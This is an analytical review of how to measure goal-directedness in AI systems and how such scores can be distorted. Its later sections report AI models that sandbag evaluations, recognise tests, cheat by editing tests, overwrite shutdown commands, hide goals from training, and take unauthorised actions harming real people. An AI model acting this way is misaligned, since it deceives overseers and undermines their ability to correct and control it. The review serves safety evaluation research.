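MacDermott and colleagues note that the score can also depend on whether a variable has two possible values or many. In an invented example, eight docks stand in a row, four at the north end and four at the south. Robot A always goes to dock 3, at the north end. Robot B goes to one of the four north docks at random.

| Options recorded | Outcomes recorded | Robot A | Robot B | Maximum |
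|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight docks | Eight docks | 2.08 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| Eight docks | North or south | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| North or south | North or south | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Eight docks | Docked or not | 0 | 0 | 2.08 |

If the observer records only the end of the row, the best available goal for robot A is "be at the north end". This goal leaves four docks equally likely, so the score is ln 8 − ln 4 = 0.69. The observer can no longer tell from the record that robot A is more selective than robot B.

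Dividing the score by its maximum doesn't stop it depending on the observer's choices. The same behaviour by Robot B scores 33% of the maximum if the observer records its options as eight docks and 100% if the observer records them as two ends.

### This cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same problem for goals themselves. In their example, a mouse may want one piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger. More generally, one goal may be a state of the world that meets certain conditions, and another may add one more condition. For instance, a tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it within a certain time. They argue that observers can't generally tell such goals apart without precise definitions, which would be highly impractical and might not work outside toy examples.

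Experiments can often distinguish between two possible goals. An observer could replace the cheese with another piece, or feed the mouse beforehand. Arghal and colleagues ran a test of this kind by putting a useless key on one of two equally short paths. The path with the key would be better only if the model's goal included an extra condition, such as holding the key on arrival.

No set of experiments can specify a goal completely, because there is always another condition to test. The measurement can still be objective, just as a ruler's readings are objective even though they are only precise to the nearest millimetre. An observer only needs to distinguish between goals when the difference matters for the purpose at hand. For example, someone protecting a larder from a mouse doesn't need to know whether it wants cheddar in particular.

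The score gives no neutral way to choose the level of detail. As in CliffWorld, an observer who looks for the best-fitting goal after seeing the behaviour tends to choose one that is too narrow.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) identifies another distortion, which arises when an observer divides some goals into many more versions than others. Suppose an observer using Orseau and colleagues' comparison gives equal prior weight to two goals, reaching the charger and reaching the window. If the observer divides the charger goal into nine versions that predict the same moves, and weights all ten goals equally, the charger's share of the prior weight rises from 50% to 90% before the robot has moved. The paper suggests treating each state in the world model as a possible goal, so the observer doesn't have to write a separate list. But the result then depends on how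 finely the model divides the world into states.

### Relative but measurable

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and they defend this partly by appealing to Dennett. They argue that, on his account, several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They add that people who probe for intentional behaviour will of course find it.

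This last claim is too strong for a measure with fixed targets. A mouse that wanders at random has a true MEG score of zero for getting cheese, whatever the observer hoped to find. Rajcic and Søgaard are also open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only in appropriate settings. They prefer to study how behaviour develops in simulations, where researchers could track features such as persistence without ascribing mental states. To track persistence, researchers would still have to decide what the system is persisting in.

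A quantity can be relative and still measurable. Perry argues in *No Speed of Light* that special relativity has no absolute motion and therefore no absolute speeds. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train going 100 km/h has a speed of 5 km/h relative to the train and about 105 km/h relative to the platform. Everyone who measures from the platform should get the same answer. Similarly, two observers who choose the same system, options, targets, goals and environment should calculate the same MEG score. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes this approach to agency. It treats the observer's choices as part of the definition of what is being measured, and compares systems only when those choices match.

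The analogy is imperfect because a simple rule converts a speed relative to the train into a speed relative to the platform, but no such rule converts one goal-directedness score into another. In the dock example, both robots score 0.69 for reaching the north end, but one scores 2.08 for reaching a particular dock and the other scores 0.69.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued that a pattern can be real even if only some observers notice it. He considered a picture of 900 black or white dots, which takes 900 bits to describe dot by dot. Suppose the dots form black and white bars, but a random 25% of them are the wrong colour. An efficient code that uses the bars then needs about 730 bits, plus a few to describe the bars. For Dennett, the pattern is real because a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone can find it. By the same standard, a goal that shortens the description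 of a system's behaviour is a real pattern in that behaviour.

But Dennett also thought that two different patterns could be equally real. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett called the analogy flawed because rival interpretations can make different predictions. Two observers might both predict someone's behaviour better than chance and still disagree about what that person will do in an important decision. If neither could improve by learning from their mistakes, there would be no deeper fact about which was right, and the choice between their interpretations would depend on practical considerations such as ease of use.

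Such ties may be less stable than they look. Suppose a robot makes ten choices between two options, and each of two proposed goals correctly predicts eight of them, but the two never fail on the same choice. Each goal scores 0.19 nats per choice if the stakes are always equal. A third goal that gives the first two equal weight predicts with certainty the six choices on which they agree and is indifferent on the other four, so it scores 0.42. This combined goal predicts better but takes longer to state, so an observer who cares enough about brevity could prefer either of the simpler ones.

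An observer has fewer plausible goals to choose from when a system has many senses and many ways of acting, because such a system fits far fewer environments than a simple one like a thermostat. As *grokking the intentional stance* explains, Dennett noted that one could attach a thermostat's control mechanism to other devices to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, since nothing in the mechanism ties it to temperature.

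### What evaluators can fix in advance

Before looking at any behaviour, evaluators can write down where the system ends, which options and outcomes to record and how finely, which goals to allow, what to compare them with, and which environments to use. This prevents them from picking whichever choices give the answer they want, and using the same choices for every system makes comparisons fairer. They can also repeat the calculation with several reasonable sets of choices. In the dock example, robot A scores at least as high as robot B with each set, so the ranking is more trustworthy than either robot's score.

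The target is easiest to choose when evaluators are worried about a particular outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that tries to block administrators' access to its server. Evaluators can define and measure that access, and they have reason to care about it whatever else the model may be pursuing. A low score would be evidence about that outcome only.

Evaluators can't list a target that nobody has thought of, and adding every available variable would make any deterministic system look goal-directed. The boundary between the system and its environment may also move during the evaluation. A language model working on a long task may save notes, write programs and start copies of itself. Whether these belong to the system depends on how the model uses them, as with Bohr's stick. Evaluators who drew the boundary around the original model would record everything the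 copies did as events in its environment.

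## How a score can mislead or be manipulated

A goal-directedness score can be wrong by accident, because the observer tested the wrong goal or the wrong situations. It can also be wrong because developers trained the system on the score, or because the system acts in a way that changes the score. Better-chosen tests usually correct accidental errors. They help less if training has already fitted the system to those tests, and may not help at all if the system can tell when it is being tested.

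All of the measures can err by accident in both directions.

| Measure | How a system with a goal can look aimless | How a system without one can look goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | Its goal isn't on the observer's list | A fixed routine happens to lead to a listed goal, and the routine isn't among the devices |
| MEG | Its goal affects few of the recorded decisions | A habit happens to suit the one environment tested |
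| Simple goals and rare success | A very short program pursues the goal, so short programs do equally well | Jammed steering always sends a robot up |
| Classifier for random rewards | Its goal is to stay where it is | It runs in circles |
| Adaptation to changed effects | It can't find out about the change | It follows the rule "switch tools after a failure" |
| Share of ability used | It can't combine the skills it has | The observer underestimated its ability |
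| Consistent choices | Its goal concerns outcomes the observer didn't ask about | It ranks outcomes accurately but never acts on the ranking |
| Consistent errors | It sabotages a different part of the work each time | It repeats a wrong date from its training data |

An observer can expose many of these mistakes by adding a goal, a rival explanation or a new environment. Goals that affect few decisions are harder to detect, because even a long record of ordinary behaviour contains little evidence of them.

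### Goals that affect few decisions

Suppose a system repeatedly chooses among four actions. It picks at random in 999 of every 1,000 decisions, and in the remaining one it takes the only action that serves its goal. Knowing the goal improves an observer's prediction of that one decision by ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, but doesn't improve predictions of the others. The average gain is therefore 0.001 × ln 4, or about 0.0014 nats per decision, compared with 1.39 for a system that pursues its goal in every decision.

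If the stakes were always equal, a system that took the best action 27.3% of the time in every decision, where chance is 25%, would have the same average. That system barely has a goal, while the first one might be waiting for an unguarded moment to copy itself to another server.

Short records make this worse. If the critical decisions come at random, 37% of records of 1,000 decisions will not contain a single one.

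Other calculations dilute the evidence less. The probability that a system is an agent grows with each critical decision, however many ordinary ones separate them. After ten critical decisions, pursuit of the goal is about 95,000 times as probable as random choice, even if the observer started with no idea of the system's error rate. The capability-conditioned score depends on the return, so if only the critical decisions affect the return, the system scores 1. An evaluator could get the same result from MEG by dividing the MEG score by the highest score that any policy could achieve for that goal. But all of these calculations require the evaluator to have thought of the goal.

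Evaluators can also deliberately put the system into high-stakes situations. If half of the tested decisions are critical, the average gain rises to 0.69 nats, and four critical decisions are enough to favour the goal over chance as an explanation by 256 to 1. This average doesn't describe ordinary use, so evaluators should report the score in critical situations (1.39 nats) separately from how often they arise (one decision in 1,000).

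This works only if evaluators know which situations are critical. If they test 100 kinds of situation equally often and the system acts on its goal in just one, the average gain is 0.014 nats. Scoring each kind separately reveals the goal, but it also creates false alarms. With four trials of each kind, a completely random system has about a 32% chance of a perfect record in at least one kind. With eight trials of each, the chance falls to about 0.15%.

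MacDermott and colleagues also describe how two almost identical policies can get very different scores. Suppose two robots follow the same rule everywhere except at the entrance to a building. Under this rule, a robot in the left wing always takes the best move towards a goal, and a robot in the right wing moves at random. Robot A enters the left wing, robot B enters the right, and neither can cross over. Robot A scores close to the maximum per decision and robot B close to zero, though they would behave alike if placed in the same wing. Starting each robot in each wing would reveal this.

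### Copied goal-directedness

A robot that doesn't plan could still reach its charger by looking up each move in a table copied from an expert. In an open grid of 100 cells, there are 10,000 combinations of robot position and charger position. If the table covers only one charger position, moving the charger reveals that the robot relies on a table. But if it covers all 10,000 combinations, the robot always behaves as the expert would, so no behavioural measure can distinguish the robot from the expert in that grid.

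On Dennett's view, a high score for this robot is not obviously an error, because the goal predicts the table's moves as well as it predicts the expert's, and the system's history and internal workings don't matter. Orseau and colleagues take a similar view of AlphaGo's purely reactive policy network.

An observer would be wrong to expect the robot to pursue the charger in situations the table doesn't cover. If any of the other 98 cells may contain a wall, there are 2⁹⁸ possible layouts for each pair of robot and charger positions, too many for any table to list. A robot that succeeds on randomly chosen layouts must therefore have more than a list of moves. It may have learned a general method by copying, but it can still apply that method in new places, which is most of what an observer wants to know.

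A table copied from an expert can also preserve the expert's outdated habits. If the expert learned to walk around an obstacle that is no longer there, the table will still produce the detour, whereas a planner with an up-to-date map would go straight.

A language model can also appear to have a goal because it is portraying a character who has one, and this apparent goal can change from story to story. A model that continues a story about a thief will write actions that serve the thief's goal, because thieves act that way in its training data. An observer who scored only this story could conclude that the model wants to steal. If the main character always takes a jewel in half of the stories and always guards it in the other half, the goal of taking the jewel scores 0.69 nats per choice in the first half alone, but zero over all the stories together. The observer therefore needs many different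 stories to find out whether the model favours any goal of its own.

The portrayal can still cause harm. If a model with access to real tools keeps playing a thief, the thief's goal may predict the model's actions for as long as the role lasts.

### Repetition that looks like persistence

Trying again is often a sign of a goal, but a system can also repeat itself because it is stuck. When Everitt and colleagues counted how many times language models measured a block, the weaker models sometimes produced the same output over and over. The researchers warned that the count can't distinguish habit from deliberate effort.

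Everitt and colleagues compared medians because a few extreme runs barely affect them. If nine runs contain 3 measurements each and a tenth contains 100, the mean is 12.7 but the median is still 3. The median would not help if the model looped in more than half of its runs. Everitt and colleagues also excluded runs that went on too long, usually past about 100 steps. Arghal and colleagues stopped their grid runs at one and a half times the length of the shortest route, because the model sometimes moved back and forth between the same cells.

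Pacing like this can score above zero on Lee and McShea's measure of persistence. A robot that alternates between one step towards its charger and one step away makes half of its moves in the right direction. In a corridor, random moves would do the same on average, so its persistence is zero. Along the edge of a grid, where only one of three possible moves leads towards the charger, its persistence is 0.25. The bacteria that Lee and McShea measured did make progress, but scored about 0.04.

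An observer can test whether a model is stuck in a loop by making further repetition pointless. For example, a model that is measuring a block to learn its height should stop when told the exact height.

### Deliberate underperformance

A capable system may do badly on purpose. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with a misaligned goal might fail a safety-relevant test if failing served that goal. Researchers call it *sandbagging* when a model hides its abilities during testing.

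Sandbagging is a particular problem for the capability-conditioned score because the model can also hold back on the subtasks used to estimate its ability. For example, random choice might give a tower of 15 cm, while the model can build one of 19 cm but builds one of 16 cm if it holds back.

| Where the model holds back | Actual tower | Estimated ability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 19 cm | 19 cm | 1 |
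| On the whole task | 16 cm | 19 cm | 0.25 |
| On the subtasks | 19 cm | 16 cm | 4 |
| On both | 16 cm | 16 cm | 1 |

An evaluator who saw a score of 4 would realise that the ability estimate was too low. If the model held back on everything, though, the evaluator would conclude that it was weak but fully willing.

There is some evidence that current models can underperform on purpose. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (CMS, 2026), a law firm's summary of a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 did so without such a prompt, after learning that a high score would stop developers from deploying it. An early version of o3, from before any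 safety training, underperformed in 1.7% of attempts, and the released version did so in 10.8%.

Ability estimates can also be too high, because models sometimes cheat on tests. AISI gave five leading models a set of cybersecurity tests, and according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five took banned shortcuts. If a model cheats on the subtasks but can't cheat on the whole task, its goal-directedness score will be too low. In the tower example, a model whose ability was 17 cm without cheating but appeared to be 19 cm would score 0.5 while doing its best.

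### Tests that models recognise

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a particular choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

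Some experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes models behave better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs of a coding task. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same mention lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%.

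If each run counts as one choice between taking the shortcut and not taking it, MEG for the shortcut is 0.05 nats without the extra sentence and 0.44 with it. The score goes up because MEG doesn't distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it. An evaluator who relied only on the score would think the model had become more likely to take the shortcut.

Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card, which reports that suppressing one internal sign of test awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which several of the suppressed features had grown stronger during alignment training.

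Models can also behave worse in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. This may be consistent with peralice's finding, since the sentence added there also revealed that the test was about behaviour.

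A model's belief that its environment is simulated can also serve as an excuse for bad behaviour. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, and frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

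Newer models behaved better in this exercise, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. The behaviour alone can't settle this, because a model that aims to stay within the rules and one that aims to pass the test would act the same way as long as they think they are being tested on whether they follow the rules.

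### Training for or against a score

Everitt and colleagues suggest developers could train models to score higher on goal-directedness, and acknowledge this might create more dangerous systems. They expect the benefit of seeing the risk clearly to outweigh this danger, because developers already have many reasons to make models more goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues similarly think their measure adds little risk, since people with bad intentions can already train a system towards a harmful goal. Orseau and colleagues propose using their comparison to design environments in which systems do best by behaving as agents.

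Training for a score could also raise it without producing the intended kind of system. A nearly random policy can raise its MEG score by getting either better or worse at the goal, unless developers make the score negative in the second case. If the measure instead searches over many goals, a robot can score highly by always moving up, because the goal of being near the top wall predicts that behaviour well. A model that builds a 17 cm tower when it could build a 19 cm one can raise its capability-conditioned score from 0.5 to 1 by becoming worse at measuring single blocks.

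Training a system to lower its score could produce the system with the rare goal described above. Suppose a learner makes 1,000 decisions, and pursuing a goal is worth 1 point in 999 of them and 1,000 points in the other. Developers subtract 2 points for every decision in which it pursues the goal. The learner does best by giving up the 999 small gains and keeping the large one. Its MEG score falls by 99.9%, but it still gets about half its original points. Training alone favours this policy, even if the learner doesn't know about the penalty or intend to deceive anyone.

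A system that understands its training could, in principle, hide a goal to stop training from changing it. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* reports that a model in training sometimes considered how its actions might shape future models, and in some cases avoided behaviour that training could reinforce. Not all of this looks hostile, as the model also sometimes added warnings or asked developers to leave its output out of training.

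It can be hard to tell whether training has removed a problem or concealed it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured how often o3 reasoned about hidden grading or oversight. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of attempts before safety training to 2.7% in the released version, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet say whether the model had learned to be honest or had learned not to write such thoughts down. They warn that training directly against a model's written reasoning, or against probes of its internal activity, may only make it better at avoiding detection.

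Avoiding training on the tests doesn't fully prevent the problem either. OpenAI included no alignment tests in the stage of training meant to make o3 more capable. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned that it was in an alignment test still rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Some evidence suggests that test scores can reflect behaviour in real use. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and found that improving performance on them also made behaviour safer in real use. This is probably because the tests closely resembled that use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, another OpenAI project, goes further by replaying the start of real conversations with a new model, which gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. This should make scores more representative of ordinary use, but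 ordinary conversations seldom contain the high-stakes decisions that would reveal a rare goal.

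## Whether a measure could track dangerous goal-directedness during training

Developers save many checkpoints while they train a model, so they could calculate a goal-directedness score for each one and investigate if it rises. Everitt and colleagues suggest monitoring their score in this way. MacDermott and colleagues hope that theirs will help companies keep track of how goal-directed their models are, and Xu and Rivera recommend adding such scores to the evaluation of potentially dangerous new models. The proposal depends on four claims:

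- Some of the most dangerous behaviour requires goal-directedness.
- Goal-directedness shows in behaviour before it does serious harm.
- Evaluators can compare scores from different checkpoints.
- Evaluators can tell a rise in dangerous goal-directedness from a rise in usefulness.

### What makes goal-directedness dangerous

A model that works hard on its user's request scores high on goal-directedness, and usually that is what the user wants. The danger is much greater if nobody intended the goal, if it concerns the distant future, if the model pursues it in many settings, or if the model resists people who try to correct it. No single score measures all four of these factors.

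| Feature | How evaluators can detect it | How they can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended goal | Score the intended goal and a suspected one where they conflict | Both goals predict the same actions in ordinary tasks |
| Long horizon | Score goals about distant outcomes | A nearer goal explains the same behaviour |
| Many settings | Score the same goal in several environments, and change what actions do | The model has a separate habit for each environment tested |
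| Resistance to correction | Tell the model to stop or change its goal, and score what it does next | The model complies only when it thinks someone is testing it |

The theorem on pseudo-terminal goals lets evaluators look for evidence of a distant goal in nearer variables, but a high score for those variables doesn't show that the model looks any further ahead. Xu and Rivera argue that their ratio of probabilities gives low scores to *myopic* policies, which optimize only for immediate reward. For example, suppose every action in every state has its own random reward, and an agent considers only the next one. Every deterministic policy is then equally likely to be the best, so the ratio is 1 for all of them and provides no evidence of a goal. If the agent also considers later rewards, some policies can be best more often than others and score above 1.

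Resistance to correction is different from ordinary persistence. In one of Everitt and colleagues' tests, a model has to build a tower of 15 blocks, and the tower collapses when it reaches a certain height. Starting again is usually welcome, but it would be worrying if the user had knocked the tower down and told the model to stop. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a more similar case, in which models working through a series of maths problems received an order to shut down partway through. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when their instructions explicitly forbade this. They may have done so only to finish the problems. Ordering the shutdown after the last problem would help to test whether they resist being switched off more generally.

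### Whether serious harm requires a goal

If Hägele and colleagues are right that advanced AI will mostly fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents, a goal-directedness score would not help predict the most likely disasters. They give a theoretical reason to doubt that models will become consistent optimisers. A language model is a dynamical system, a system in which each state leads to the next by some rule, and almost no possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective.

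Training doesn't pick systems at random, so the rarity of optimisers among dynamical systems is only weak evidence that training won't produce one. Almost no dynamical systems translate French, for example, but training produces models that do. A model also doesn't have to be a perfect optimiser to do harm. The argument that AI systems could cause harm by accident is stronger. It means that a measure of goal-directedness could help track only harms that take sustained effort, such as gaining resources while evading oversight. Developers need other tests for accidents and for models that faithfully carry out a malicious user's request.

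Hägele and colleagues add that language models are not optimisers before reinforcement learning and have to learn to act like optimisers. Xu and Rivera similarly suggest that earlier training, which corrects a model on every word, could teach it a lot without making it goal-directed. If so, reinforcement learning is the most important stage to monitor.

### Whether a goal would show in time

A model could acquire an unintended goal and behave well until that goal gave it a reason not to. It might also recognise the tests. But testing throughout training has an advantage over testing only the finished model, because earlier checkpoints are generally less able to recognise a test or plan around it. If a goal forms gradually, evaluators may detect it before the model is able to hide it.

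A little evidence suggests that planning develops gradually. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied small language models learning to solve chess puzzles by reinforcement learning. The models improved faster at choosing candidate moves than at searching ahead, and lines of more than five moves remained difficult. If larger models develop similarly, scores for nearby goals should rise before scores for distant ones. However, the study covered only one game, and the models' goal was the intended one.

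Evaluators could also miss a change that happens between checkpoints. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), which examined small models' internal activations every 300 training steps, acknowledges that it would miss anything that appeared and reversed between two samples. Behavioural scores taken at intervals have the same limitation. A brief change matters less if it leaves no trace in the final model, but a lasting change could begin just after one checkpoint and grow for hundreds of steps before the next.

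### Making scores comparable

Because MEG is summed over decisions, a checkpoint that works for longer gets a higher score. If a goal improves prediction by 0.3 nats per decision, an increase from 20 decisions to 200 raises the score from 6 nats to 60, even though the model pursues the goal no more consistently.

Dividing the score by the number of decisions solves this problem, but the score can still rise when a model gets new options. If developers give later checkpoints eight tools instead of four, the score of a model that always picks the best tool rises from 1.39 to 2.08 nats per decision, so evaluators also have to keep the options fixed.

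Training can also change which situations a model meets. The robot described earlier always makes the best move in a building's left wing and moves at random in the right. If training changes only its choice at the entrance, so that it spends 80% of its time in the left wing instead of 20%, the share of its moves that are best rises from 40% to 85%. With four possible moves and equal stakes, MEG rises from 0.05 to 0.80 nats per decision, although the robot behaves as before in both wings.

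*Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) compared robot policies by testing every checkpoint on the same fixed plan of scenarios, because the value estimates recorded during training came from a changing mix of states. The tests used random seeds that had not occurred in training and left out the random exploration that training used. How far a system starts from its goal also matters, since Arghal and colleagues found that their language model's behaviour varied more when it was further away.

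A more capable checkpoint will usually have a higher MEG score even on identical tests, because MEG depends on performance. The capability-conditioned score corrects for this only if evaluators measure ability again at each checkpoint. If random choice gives a 15 cm tower and training raises the tallest tower a model can build from 17 to 19 cm, a model that always does its best would score (19 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 2 with the old estimate of 17 cm, instead of 1.

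### Telling danger from usefulness

Better planning and greater persistence make a model more useful if it has the right goal and more dangerous if it has the wrong one. A score for the requested goal rises in both cases whenever the two goals require the same actions, so evaluators need a way to tell the two cases apart.

Sometimes an independent measure of success is enough to show that training has gone wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer questions by searching for information. Its reward included points for searching, citing sources and using the right format. Reward and accuracy rose together at first, but the model then learned to earn reward by appearing to research well while its answers got worse. By step 1,000, the training score was about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

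The developers could see this because they knew the correct answers. When nobody has an independent measure of success, or when a model does well at both goals, evaluators have to create situations where the goals conflict.

### A workable protocol

Before training, developers could write down the test environments and starting states, the options in each, the outcomes to record and the goals to test. They would keep these tests out of training and run them on every checkpoint with the same settings. For each goal, they would calculate MEG per decision and make it negative if the model did worse than chance. They would measure ability separately, and repeat some tests after changing the consequences of the model's actions.

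Suppose a coding agent has to choose between two patches for a program, only one of which works. In ordinary tasks, only the working patch passes the automatic tests. In conflict tasks, the tests contain a mistake, so only the faulty patch passes. The figures below are invented, and each assumes 200 decisions.

| Situation | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task: picks the working patch | 70% | 90% |
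| Ordinary task: identifies the working patch when asked | 72% | 92% |
| Conflict task: picks the faulty patch | 45% | 80% |
| Conflict task: identifies the working patch when asked | 70% | 90% |
| Conflict task without the automatic tests: picks the faulty patch | 44% | 25% |
| Conflict task after the user objects: picks the faulty patch | 32% | 12% |

In ordinary tasks, MEG for the goal of giving the user a working program rises from 0.08 to 0.37 nats. The capability-conditioned score rises only from 0.91 to 0.95, so nearly all of the rise in MEG comes from greater ability. The goal of passing the tests has the same scores, because the two goals always favour the same actions in these tasks.

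The difference appears on the conflict tasks, where MEG for passing the tests rises from about zero to 0.19 nats. Checkpoint B can usually identify the working patch, so ignorance can't explain most of the increase. It mostly stops choosing the faulty patch when the developers remove the tests, so some other feature of that patch, such as its length, can't fully explain the choice. It also backs down when the user objects. The developers have found an unintended goal but no resistance to correction, and they would need longer tasks to test for a long horizon.

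The rise from 45% to 80% is about eight standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But developers who test many goals at many checkpoints will get false alarms. For example, testing 20 goals at 50 checkpoints would produce about 50 false alarms if chance alone exceeds the threshold 5% of the time. Developers should therefore repeat any surprising result on new scenarios.

### Evidence from training runs

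No published study appears to calculate MEG or the capability-conditioned score across a language model's checkpoints. Xu and Rivera did apply their classifier to policies with different amounts of training in Taxi, a simple game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. The classifier estimated whether a policy came from a sparse or a dense reward. Its ratings stayed near zero for policies ranging from lightly to heavily trained.

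A flat result could mean that goal-directedness didn't change or that the classifiers couldn't detect a change. In another check, Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 of the 500 actions in each policy so that it got stuck in loops, and the ratings stayed about the same. They also warn that a classifier may learn to recognise how much training a policy has had. Its ratings would then rise convincingly across checkpoints even though it wasn't measuring goal-directedness.

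Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tracked a possible sign of dangerous goals in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model. They gave 16 checkpoints the same 76 tasks. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. It must explain what it would do, including any steps people might not immediately notice. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed *instrumental* behaviour, such as deception or evading shutdown.

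| Stage of training | Instrumental answers |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Developers who compared only the first and last rows would have missed the rise. The later fall suggests that instrumental behaviour needn't increase with usefulness. This reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to problems that a computer could check, which gave the model little direct reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone. A larger model from the same family also fell overall, from 35.5% to 22.4%, but Alparslan and colleagues didn't test its intermediate checkpoints.

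The exact peak is uncertain. The rate was 34.2% at step 175, only nine tasks fewer than at step 200. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of answers from the final model but on only 55% at step 200, little better than chance. The researchers limited answers to 1,024 tokens. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer, some answers may have been cut off before describing a plan, which could account for part of the fall. Because the model only described what it would do, training may have made such answers less likely without changing how it would act.

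*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the protocol by making an unintended goal conflict with the intended one. The unintended goal is to satisfy the *grader*, the automatic process that scores a model's outputs during training. When the grader rewards what developers want, a model with this goal behaves just like one that does what developers want, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

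The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how any AI behaved, so the models had no examples to imitate.

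The checkpoints came from OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning, without any safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but it can finish its task only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

These figures are enough to calculate MEG for the goal of doing what the grader rewards. Averaged over the two beliefs, the early checkpoint does what the grader rewards in 58% of runs and the late one in 89%, so MEG rises from 0.01 to 0.35 nats, where the maximum is 0.69. The goal of doing what leadership wants has the same scores, because here the grader always rewards the opposite of what leadership wants. The sign is needed to tell the two goals apart, and it is positive for the grader.

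A test that tempted the model to falsify reports gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding tests with documents about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the grader's influence grew during training compared with the influence of users, leadership and an invented EU law. The relative influence of those three changed comparatively little. The grader's growth was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

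Later checkpoints might just have learned the documents better. The stable balance among the other parties doesn't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and leadership will show no difference however well it learns the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and found that none adequately accounted for the results.

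The researchers checked the method on models trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. They had to revise their documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so a score near zero on a new model might just mean that the documents failed to change its behaviour. The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run.

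Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The grader's effect on one choice of coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The researchers suggest that developers could treat a sudden rise in this effect as a warning that a grader is rewarding something they didn't intend, but have not yet shown that this works during a training run.

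Two more obvious signs changed little between the early and late checkpoints of o3. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal an interest in the grader, the checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs and acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya had found that explicit reasoning about graders increased over the same training run.

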